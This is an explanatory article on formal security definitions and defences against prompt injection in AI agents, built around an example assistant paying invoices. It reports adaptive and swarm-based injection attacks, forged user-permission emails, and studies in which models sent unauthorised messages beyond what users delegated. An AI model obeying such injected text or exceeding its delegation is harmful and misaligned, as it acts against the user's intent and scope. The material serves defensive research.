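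They tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They paired 16 user tasks with 9 attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times on each of three models (GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5), for 1,296 attacked runs. Only two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 on a task that asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, much like Alice's false invoice. Randori's program had endorsed the contents, so the payment went through. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but the agent also can't pay a genuine bill from a file.

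These are the shares of tasks completed without an attack:

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Not reported | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | Not reported | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | Not reported | 37.5% |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and nearly twice as many as CaMeL did with them. But some of this advantage comes from Randori's tools having less strict policies than CaMeL's, as Garby and colleagues acknowledge, and endorsement relaxes those policies further. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are wide, at roughly 19 to 27 percentage points either way.

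The low number of successful attacks is weak evidence that the label checks themselves work. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool call that a program written for the user's task would never contain, so writing the program first was generally enough to stop it. Even without policies, CaMeL allowed only 5 successful attacks in 622 completed runs, compared with none in 588 with policies.

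Two of those five successes were in pairs where writing the program first should have been enough to stop the attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a program that could use any of the agent's tools to carry out whatever instructions the file contained, so the attacker could still choose the actions even though the program was fixed in advance.

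### What shared servers add

The theorem assumes that a reply depends only on the conversation, which may not hold on a server with many customers. *Quantamination* (2026) describes a case in which one customer's text affects another customer's output. Some servers round the model's internal numbers to save computation, and some settings choose the rounding scale from all the requests in a batch. An attacker whose request shares a batch with a victim's can use the resulting changes to infer something about the victim's data.

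The same effect could let a stranger's text influence Alice's privileged model without entering its context. Redirecting a payment this way would probably be very hard, but noninterference forbids even a small influence. Choosing the scale separately for each token removes the problem, and many servers already do so.

Other changes on the server may be harmless. Hydari and Iqbal say that a fixed seed usually can't control model versions, routing or batching in a hosted service. If the provider switches to a new model at noon, Alice's assistant may behave differently in the afternoon, but this breaks noninterference only if untrusted text affects which version she gets.

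Batching could create such a connection. A longer email may take the quarantined model longer to process, so the privileged model's next request arrives later and joins a different batch. *CoRun* reduces this kind of variation by padding batches to fixed shapes.

LLMbda's theorem also covers only the results of a run, not how long it takes. Servers often save their intermediate work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. *Mirage* (2026) explains that the first token then arrives much faster, so an attacker can find out whether someone else has recently used a particular text. This threatens Alice's confidentiality more than her payments.

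Servers can keep each customer's saved work separate, though this slows them somewhat, and the separation can fail. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) tested seven families of models on servers that shared saved work with one another. In every family, a request could reuse work that the original server would have kept separate.

Gray and Syverson's definition covers timing, because it includes what an observer sees at every tick of the best clock available. But they describe it as an ideal and consider real systems too complex to satisfy it fully while still doing their job.

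## Why can a model that reads untrusted text not be noninterfering?

Garby and colleagues' theorem holds because the harness keeps untrusted text out of the conversations that produce trusted results. In many agents, though, the same model reads Alice's email and chooses the payment. Noninterference then fails for two reasons. One comes from the architecture of language models, and a different architecture might remove it. The other would remain under any architecture, because Alice's task requires the email to affect the payment.

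### How an email affects every later token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. After the last layer, the hidden state $h$ of the final token determines the probabilities of the next token:

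$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Softmax converts the token scores $Wh + b$ into probabilities, where $W$ and $b$ are fixed after training. The model computes each token of a tool call this way from everything earlier in the context, including the email.

This doesn't yet prove that the email matters, because a model could in effect multiply the email's contribution by zero. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that this almost never happens to the hidden state. If a developer picks a transformer's starting weights at random and trains it for any finite number of steps, then with probability 1, any two different prompts give different hidden states at the final token.

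The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. A transformer combines smooth operations such as sums and exponentials, so this function is real-analytic (near every point, it equals a power series). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. This one isn't zero everywhere, because the paper constructs weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Random starting weights therefore avoid the zero set with probability 1, and the proof shows that gradient descent, the usual training method, never moves the weights into it. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six real models, in which no two prompts had the same hidden state.

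The theorem covers only hidden states, so the next-token probabilities need a separate argument. Two hidden states $h$ and $h'$ give the same probabilities only if $W(h - h')$ adds the same amount to every token's score. A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so two different hidden states would meet this condition only through an unlikely coincidence in $W$. Different emails therefore give different next-token probabilities unless the weights are specially arranged. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, and Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that rounding a model's numbers can give two prompts the same hidden state.

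If the decoder always picks the most probable token, a tiny change in the token probabilities usually leaves the tool call unchanged. If the decoder draws tokens at random, the probability of each tool call almost certainly changes, perhaps by one part in a billion. Even a change that small violates probabilistic noninterference. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves that a system has probabilistic interference exactly when the restricted input has a causal effect of any size on the protected output.

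A model could still ignore the email for practical purposes if someone set its weights by hand so that one tool call was overwhelmingly likely after every email. But training only improves a model's behaviour on the examples it sees, and gives no guarantee about other emails. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, consider noninterference "too strong" a target for agents because any token may weakly affect any later one. They think an analysis that tries to establish zero influence will either flag nearly everything or take too long to run.

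### Why "almost no influence" is a weak guarantee

Perhaps Alice could let emails have a very small influence on her agent. *Combining Classical and Probabilistic Independence Reasoning* (2024) defines a similar allowance in cryptography, $\varepsilon$-statistical secrecy, under which an attacker may guess a secret bit with probability at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$. An equivalent rule for an agent would limit the statistical distance between its actions after any two emails to $\varepsilon$. *Smoothed Analysis of Dynamic Graph Algorithms* (2025) explains that this distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If $\varepsilon$ were one in a billion for a whole run, no email could raise the probability of paying a thief by more than that.

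A small influence on each token can add up. Suppose that, whatever the model has written so far, switching from one email to another changes the next token's distribution by at most $\varepsilon$. To bound the effect on $n$ tokens, consider runs in which the model writes the first $k$ tokens with email 1 in its context and the rest with email 2. Increasing $k$ by one changes how the model produces a single token, so it changes the distribution of the whole output by at most $\varepsilon$. Going from $k = 0$ (only email 2) to $k = n$ (only email 1) takes $n$ such steps, so the total distance is at most $n\varepsilon$. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) uses this argument to compare an exact text distribution with an approximate one.

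A slightly better bound comes from running the two versions side by side and matching their random choices as closely as possible. While the texts agree, the next tokens can be made to agree with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, so

$$\Delta \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n \le n\varepsilon.$$

*SimpleMark* (2026) proves a bound of this form for watermarked text.

These are upper limits, but an attack can reach the tighter one. Suppose the model never considers a second payment after reading a newsletter, but after reading the attacker's email it has a 0.1% chance of considering one at each token, and always makes the payment once it does. Over 1,000 tokens, the probability of a second payment is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Even at 0.001% per token, the probability reaches 18% over 20,000 tokens, which an agent that reasons at length can write.

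The bound must also hold for every email, because the attacker chooses which one to send. An average over ordinary emails is weak evidence about the worst one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. If one in a trillion of them redirected payments, random testing would almost certainly miss them all, but an attacker who searched intelligently might find one.

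### What attackers find when they search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one. Ten of the defences were mainly meant to stop prompt injection, and two to stop users from getting harmful answers. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers used programs that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition with over 500 human attackers.

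Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, only changed the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Separate models that scan for injections did no better, except for PIGuard, which still let through 71% of attacks. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time.

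In one successful attack, the attacker told the agent that it had to invite a new user to a Slack workspace before it could finish the task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the injected step appears to serve that request.

Newer models resist much better, though none has been immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an attacker can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite another test of Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time,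 so some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others.

By late 2026, human attackers were having little success against the best models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, therefore used 16 AI agents that shared notes and copied one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make a model call a harmless tool that had nothing to do with the user's task. For example, a model that had just booked a tutoring session might be tricked into recording a blood pressure reading. Harmless goals show whether a model follows injected text at all, since it can't refuse merely because the action looks dangerous. The researchers turned off any defences outside the Gemini models. These are the shares of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt:

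| Model under attack | 150 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

A tester using only Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker would have found no weakness in Gemini 4 Argon. The stronger attacker succeeded against it in a third of the scenarios. Among other things, it was better at making the injected call look like a step the user's task depended on.

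*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an attack on an email assistant that used no obvious injection phrases. The user had asked the assistant only to read and summarise, but its developer's instructions let it send email when appropriate. The attacking model often forged an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both attacker and target, the attack worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails.

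Rules enforced by ordinary code have held up better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in the application's code prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) also found that some defences built into the surrounding system still protected against adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks tool calls against a list of rules. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, so this is only weak evidence that Progent would withstand a determined attacker.

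None of these experiments proves that every possible model can be fooled. Narisetty and colleagues draw the more cautious conclusion that defences inside the model provide no guarantee.

### Tasks that need the email to matter

Now suppose that someone did build a model whose actions never varied with untrusted text. It would be useless for paying invoices. The proof needs the formal version of the distinction that Costa and colleagues draw between data-dependent tasks and others. They describe a task by a user's request, a list of tools, and a set $D$ of states that the data might be in at the start. For each state $d$, let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences that solve the task, where a sequence consists of tool calls and a final answer. The task is data-independent if

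$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one sequence works in every state. Otherwise it is data-dependent.

This definition covers trusted data as well as untrusted data. If Alice asks her assistant to pay wages from her own ledger, the right payments depend on the ledger, but noninterference allows this because the ledger is trusted. The conflict arises only if the right actions depend on untrusted data. So let $S(t,u)$ be the set of correct action sequences when the trusted input is $t$ and the untrusted text is $u$, and suppose that for some $t$ no sequence is correct for every $u$:

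$$\bigcap_{u} S(t,u) = \varnothing.$$

A deterministic agent that satisfies noninterference performs the same sequence $a$ for every $u$. If it always succeeded, $a$ would belong to every $S(t,u)$ and therefore to their intersection, which is empty. So the agent must fail for at least one $u$.

Random choices don't help much. Suppose two emails $u$ and $u'$ have no correct sequence in common. Under probabilistic noninterference, the agent's actions have the same distribution after both, so

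$$\Pr[\text{success} \mid u] + \Pr[\text{success} \mid u'] \le 1.$$

The agent must therefore fail at least half the time on one of them. With more possibilities, the highest success rate it can guarantee is lower. If an invoice could be for any whole number of dollars from 1 to 10,000, the agent will get at least one amount right no more than once in 10,000 tries on average.

Alice's four emails show the conflict. An assistant that always paid the supplier $500 without a reference would correctly handle the genuine invoice, and also the invoice with the sentence naming another payee, if that invoice was otherwise genuine. But it would omit reference 1147 when the supplier asked for it, and it would pay the false invoice. An assistant that never paid would correctly handle only the false invoice.

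Nothing in the proof is specific to language models, so it also applies to a human bookkeeper or a ten-line program. Under noninterference, a bookkeeper would have to decide what to pay before opening the mail. Greater capability, better training or a new architecture can't free a model from this constraint.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a related result about agents that are allowed to use the email. Their example is a request for a travel refund that says the department head has approved it. In one case the claim is true, and in the other an attacker wrote the same words. If the agent can't verify the claim and sees the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability $p$ in both. It then wrongly pays the attacker with probability $p$ and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability $1 - p$, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. The theorem doesn't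 establish that such a pair of cases exists for every agent, and a reliable way to check approvals would let the agent tell these two apart. Noninterference creates the same problem even when the emails are easy to tell apart, because it doesn't let the agent act on the difference.

### What noninterference can still define

Noninterference for all consequential actions is sufficient for safety from prompt injection, but violating it is a poor definition of an attack. The genuine invoice changes the assistant's actions just as the malicious one does, so this definition would classify every bill a supplier sends Alice as an attack.

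Confidentiality has the same problem. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that shares its user's free times with anyone who asks for a meeting. The user wants this disclosure, but noninterference forbids it. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference for FIDES because, in practice, an agent that had read something secret could no longer call any tool with publicly visible effects.

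Noninterference can still be the right requirement for some outputs. Let $g$ pick out part of the agent's actions, such as which tools it calls and in what order. The requirement becomes

$$g(A(t,u)) = g(A(t,u')) \quad \text{for all } t, u \text{ and } u'.$$

The impossibility proof now applies only if the correct value of $g$ depends on untrusted text. For example, when an agent summarises three emails for a colleague, the summary has to depend on the emails, but the choice of tools and recipient need not. Costa and colleagues classify 90% of AgentDojo's travel tasks, but only 57% of its Slack tasks, as solvable with a fixed plan of this kind.

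This narrower requirement would stop every attack that Kurakin and colleagues tried, because their attackers always wanted an extra call to an unrelated tool. A plan written before the agent read any untrusted text would not have included that call.

Noninterference doesn't suit tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the choice of tool. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event only if it finds one. Similarly, Alice wants her assistant to pay an invoice only if it is genuine. If the assistant's plan always includes one payment, noninterference holds for the choice of tool, but the assistant also pays the invoice when it is false. Alice needs a condition that lets the email influence the account number, the amount and the decision to pay in some ways but not others.

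## Which weaker conditions separate injection from ordinary use of data?

Noninterference counts every effect of an email on a payment as a violation, so it can't distinguish a genuine invoice from a malicious one. Researchers have proposed weaker conditions that permit some effects. These conditions differ mainly in who or what decides which effects are acceptable.

### An agent that never obeys

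In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol compares an agent with a hypothetical reference agent. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner writes from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives, and both run under the same monitor. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text. It still does the work the plan gives it, such as summarising an email. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

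A leak involves two runs, $r_1$ and $r_2$, in which the user's private data differs. If $\mathrm{Act}(r)$ is what the attacker sends during a run and $\mathrm{Obs}(r)$ is what the attacker sees, the two runs leak if

$$\mathrm{Act}(r_1) = \mathrm{Act}(r_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Obs}(r_1) \neq \mathrm{Obs}(r_2).$$

The attacker sent the same text in runs $r_1$ and $r_2$ but saw different results, so the results reveal something about the private data. Relative security requires that, for every such pair, the reference agent also has two runs that leak, with the same private data as $r_1$ and $r_2$. The attacker may send a different text in the reference runs, as long as it is the same in both.

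This freedom matters in Meeting Reply, a version of the calendar assistant described earlier that shares Alice's calendar with anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. Alice didn't authorise this, but the attacker could have got the calendar from the reference agent by requesting a meeting, so the agent's response doesn't violate relative security.

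In a second example, Reset Code, the agent also holds a private reset code, and the attacker asks it by email to include the code in its reply. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so this agent does not satisfy relative security. The model follows an injected instruction in both examples, but only in Reset Code does the attacker learn something that an honest request could not have revealed.

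The idea comes from research on processors. To save time, a processor may run instructions before it knows whether the program needs them, and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited this to read secrets. A program is relatively secure if running ahead leaks nothing that running in order wouldn't leak. Programmers can insert a fence, which stops the processor from running ahead at a chosen point.

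### The fence theorem

In an agent, a fence works by revoking tools. Suppose Alice's assistant looks up her account number and then reads an email to summarise it. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address on the attacker's server that includes the number, which would send the number to the attacker. If the monitor revokes the fetching tool when the assistant reads the email, the injected call fails and the attacker sees nothing.

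Dongol's fence theorem generalises this. If the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model obeys injected text on a schedule fixed in advance. The arguments of an injected call may contain secrets, but secrets can't affect when the model makes the call.
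- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing, and doesn't see refused calls. A difference in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak by itself.
- The run ends. For an agent that runs in a loop, the theorem requires instead that the model can't go on obeying forever.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent that has the same email and the same private data. Whenever the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor silently refuses it and the reference agent waits. The agents take all other steps together, and the monitor gives both the same answers. The attacker therefore sees the same thing in both runs.

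Dongol tests three plans that read an email, read a secret and lock the sending tool in different orders. Only the plan that locks the tool before reading the email is safe. If the lock comes last, an injected call can send the secret first. If the agent locks the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injected call can still send whatever the agent already had in memory.

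In the example of Alice's invoice, the fence has to cover the payment tool, because an injection could make the agent call it. Her bill then goes unpaid, as it did under Biba's low-water-mark policy. This isn't a failure under relative security, because the reference agent can't pay either. A monitor that refuses every call also satisfies relative security, so designers have to test separately whether the agent can do its job.

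### Twenty-five small agents

Dongol applied the definition to 25 small agents and proved the results in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker. The proofs, about 31,600 lines written with the help of Claude Code, show that ten of the agents are secure and nine leak. The other six are secure under some assumptions and leak under others. Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the particular attack that Dongol modelled. These are some of the results:

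| Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|
| May send one message per run, and sends the planned one before reading the email | Secure if injections can only try to send messages |
| May send one message per run, but reads the email first | Leaks, because an injected message can use up the allowance |
| Works in a loop and regains its tools each round, with old emails still in its context | Leaks |
| Works in the same loop, but starts each round with a fresh context | Secure |
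| Marks untrusted text so that the model will not obey it | Leaks unless the model respects the marks |
| Fences off its tools, but an injected program can overwrite a variable that the plan later sends | Leaks unless the harness discards what the program writes |
| Uses a quarantined model and blocks messages derived from private data | Secure, but also blocks the honest reply, and leaks if the attacker can see refused messages |

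The two kinds of approval described earlier are further cases. If Alice's approval covers the next message whatever it contains, an injected message also uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply she approved. If her approval covers one exact message, the agent is secure against an attacker who sees only what the agent sends.

An attacker who can also see when messages are sent may still learn something. Suppose the injection tells the model to send a private value immediately. The monitor blocks the message unless the value matches the approved reply, in which case the reply goes out one step early. The timing reveals whether the two match. If the approved reply is "yes" and the private value can only be "yes" or "no", the attacker learns the value.

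Dongol also modelled the GitHub attack described earlier. Revoking the agent's tool for publishing changes as soon as the agent reads a stranger's bug report stops the attack, but it would also stop the agent from publishing a fix for the bug.

### What relative security misses

Suppose the assistant obeys the last of Alice's four emails and pays the attacker $500. The attacker receives the same amount whatever Alice's private data is, so nothing leaks and the assistant is relatively secure. Dongol's definition therefore leaves out attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything. The email would count as an attack only if it also extracted information, for example by making the assistant put Alice's bank balance in the payment reference.

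One could extend the comparison to payments by asking whether any email would lead the reference agent to make the same payment. If Alice's plan takes the account number from the invoice, an attacker could get the $500 from the reference agent with a false invoice, so the extended condition would accept the theft. If the plan takes the account number from Alice's supplier list, no email could make the reference agent pay the attacker, so the condition would reject the theft.

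The definition also requires a plan that exists before the agent reads untrusted text. In the basic agent loop, the model chooses each tool call as it goes, so a reference agent has no plan to follow. Dongol also excludes models that decide when to obey by looking at a secret, and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

Even for leaks, relative security limits which secrets an attacker can distinguish but not how much a single run reveals. Suppose Alice's plan answers each invoice with "yes" or "no", depending on whether her bank balance covers it. For any two balances, some invoice amount gets a "yes" for the higher balance and a "no" for the lower. The reference agent has a leak for every pair of balances, so relative security accepts an injection that makes the real agent send the exact balance.

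Dongol uses a similar example, in which the attacker guesses a secret, to motivate a stricter version called uniform relative security. Under this version, the attacker's input to the reference agent may depend only on the attacker's input to the real one. The invoice amount can no longer vary with the balances being compared, so some pairs of balances get the same answer, and the stricter version rejects the injection.

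Relative security is also not monotonic, since removing a tool can turn a secure agent into an insecure one. Suppose a plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection makes the agent fetch a web address containing the same secret. This agent is relatively secure because the reference agent leaks the secret too. If the agent's sending tool is revoked, the reference agent no longer leaks the secret but the injected call still does, so the agent becomes insecure.

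It is not compositional either. The assistant that summarises emails is secure with only the mailbox tool or only the fetching tool, but leaks with both. Designers therefore can't verify the parts of an agent separately and must recheck the whole agent after each change.

### Counting only direct copies

FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built, aims for explicit secrecy, which ignores what an observer could infer from the agent's choices. Take the sequence of steps in one run, and let $g$ be the function that gives the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. Write $d_1 =_L d_2$ if two sets of data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires

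$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

If the agent takes the same steps with different secrets, the public data must be the same. Because the steps are held fixed, this condition ignores anything revealed by the choice or order of tool calls. It also ignores timing and the length of network packets. TaintDroid, which tracks private data on phones, makes the same trade-off.

The formula is looser than this description suggests. It fixes the arguments of each tool call to their values in the original run, so it would accept an agent that reads a secret into its context and then passes that secret to a public tool. FIDES itself can still block that call, because its monitor labels the arguments and checks them against the tool's policy.

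As mentioned earlier, Costa and colleagues also assume that the model is deterministic, which gives each step only one possible successor.

Explicit secrecy can miss some leaks, as an example from Dongol shows. A quarantined model reads an email and Alice's private notes, and the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. Both digits are public constants, so labels that track only copied data allow either message. But an injection can make the model's answer depend on the notes, so the digit reveals one bit of them.

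Dongol compares several conditions on this agent and the two earlier agents. One is delimited release, a classical condition under which a policy lists what a system may reveal.

| Condition | Meeting Reply | Reset Code | Agent that sends 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Explicit secrecy | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Delimited release, with a policy that permits the calendar | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
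| Relative security | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

Integrity is the relevant property for payments. Costa and colleagues conclude that taint tracking can enforce both integrity and explicit secrecy, but their formal appendix deals only with secrecy. It proves a lemma that $g$ correctly reproduces the final data of a run, and it neither defines integrity nor states a theorem about it.

The natural counterpart would hold the steps fixed, change the email and require the same payment. This doesn't suit Alice, because it would forbid the assistant from copying the amount from a genuine invoice, which she wants it to do, but would still let an email influence whether the assistant pays at all. FIDES's monitor is more useful here than the formal condition, because it labels the decision to pay separately from the arguments.

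### Listing the permitted influence in advance

AgentSecBench, the framework from Alpay and Alpay, requires someone to specify what the agent may use. A function $L$ picks out the permitted information in an untrusted text, and $\mathrm{Bad}$ is an event that the policy forbids. Let $u$ be any text that an attacker might write and $u_0$ a harmless text with the same permitted information, so that $L(u) = L(u_0)$. The agent satisfies the condition if

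$$\big|\Pr[\mathrm{Bad} \mid u] - \Pr[\mathrm{Bad} \mid u_0]\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the designer will tolerate. Judgment integrity has a similar form but does not specify which changes are relevant to the task. In AgentSecBench, the designer decides this by choosing $L$.

Suppose $L$ gives the supplier's name, the amount and any payment reference, and $\mathrm{Bad}$ is a payment to an account outside Alice's supplier list. The request to quote reference 1147 changes $L$, so the assistant may act on it. If the rest of the invoice is genuine, the sentence telling the assistant to pay someone else leaves $L$ unchanged, so it must not make $\mathrm{Bad}$ noticeably more likely. This condition can separate the two instructions, which a ban on following instructions in emails could not do.

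The false invoice still gets paid if the attacker is on the supplier list, perhaps as a real supplier who bills for work that nobody did, because the assistant's payment is then not a forbidden event. Alice could define the forbidden event more strictly, as any payment without a matching order, but that definition relies on her records as well as the email.

Choosing $L$ is harder if the account number has to come from the email. The last email may contain two account numbers, one in the invoice and one in the attacker's sentence, and $L$ has to specify which one to use. A program could do this reliably if every supplier used a fixed invoice format. For ordinary emails, the designer would probably need a language model to find the right number, and the attacker could try to mislead that model too.

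Alpay and Alpay turned the definition into three tests, which they call games. In the instruction game, a document tells the model to output a marker string instead of only summarising. In the retrieval game, the context includes a secret that belongs to another customer. In the tool game, a tool's output asks the model to call a forbidden tool. They ran eight tasks per game on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with six defence settings. Each hostile text had a harmless counterpart, for 576 runs in total. The table gives the number of violations in each set of 16 hostile runs:

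| Defence | Instruction game | Retrieval game | Tool game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removal of other customers' data | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Removal of forbidden tool requests | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Combined defence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The instruction game barely tests the defences, because the models never output the marker even without them. In the retrieval game, the models leaked more often with delimiters, but this could be chance, since each setting had only 16 runs. Both models are also far smaller than those in current agents, so the rates are a poor guide to how real systems behave.

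The clearest difference is between marking text and removing it. Alpay and Alpay record whether the forbidden string is still visible to the model after each defence has run. The combined defence removed it every time, and delimiters never did. Once the string is gone, the model can output it only by chance, so the test's design almost guarantees the combined defence's scores of zero. A designer can verify the removal without understanding the model. But removal doesn't help with information the task needs, such as the account number when Alice's records don't contain it.

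### Judging an action by its setting

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose a broader standard based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum developed in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A patient may tell a doctor about an illness, for instance, but the doctor may not pass this on to the patient's employer. Nissenbaum describes each flow by five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend to an agent's actions:

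| Parameter | Question about the action | Alice's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The supplier |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The holder of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests does it affect? | Alice's |
| Information type | What does the request ask for? | A payment of $500 |
| Transmission principle | What authorises it? | Alice asked to pay this bill, for work the supplier did |

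An attack supplies a false value for one of these parameters, or persuades the agent that an action is legitimate when it isn't. This definition fits all four of Alice's emails. Suppliers normally ask customers to quote a reference, so the assistant should follow that line. The false invoice claims an authorisation that doesn't exist, because nobody did the work. The last email changes the receiver, and a business wouldn't normally redirect a payment because of one unverified sentence. Unlike definitions based on injected instructions, this one covers the false invoice. But it gives the right answers only if the assistant knows the facts, such as whether anyone did the work.

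Current defences often don't account for these parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. For example, one version claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, an injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored poorly partly because the emails contained no typical attack phrases, and partly because a detector that receives only the email can't determine what the user authorised.

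When the user asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. MetaSecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist familiar injection attacks, replied to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively, so this training did not keep it within the user's request.

Some failures occur without an attacker. In one test, a colleague's email asked the agent to do something it was allowed to do, such as updating a tracker, and also to send an unapproved message to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models stopped sending them.

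In another test, agents received a request beyond what the user had delegated to them, and they were less likely to carry it out if they had seen earlier examples of requests the user permitted. With those examples, the rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. An attacker who could influence those earlier exchanges might also teach an agent the wrong limits.

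### Why agents may remain vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that a fixed policy can't stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. They prove this for any two situations that look identical to the agent but in which the same action is right in one and wrong in the other.

The claim that agents may *always* be vulnerable also assumes that some such pair will remain whatever an agent verifies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that, given this assumption, the trade-off persists under every available method of verification. They don't prove the assumption itself, which depends on what a particular agent can check and what the attacker can control. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

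Verification can remove a particular pair. A cryptographic signature could confirm who sent an invoice, Alice's order records could show whether she bought anything, and the assistant could ask her when it is unsure. Each covers only some cases. A signature stops an impostor but not a real supplier who charges for paper that never arrived, and Alice may not know whether it arrived. Still, an assistant that makes only a few kinds of payment, with good records for each, could have few ambiguous cases left.

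### Who has to supply the standard?

Relative security relies on whoever writes or approves the reference agent's plan to limit what it reveals. If the plan reveals too much, an agent that reveals the same information still satisfies the condition. Dongol proves that if the reference agent reveals no more than a stated part of the private data, a relatively secure agent also reveals no more than that part. A reviewer who confirms that Alice's plan can disclose only her calendar therefore doesn't have to consider what else an injection might make the agent disclose.

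AgentSecBench's condition depends on a release policy, so someone must decide for each task which facts in an email are allowed to matter and which results are forbidden. Explicit secrecy needs a simpler policy of data labels and tool rules, but it ignores influence through the agent's choices.

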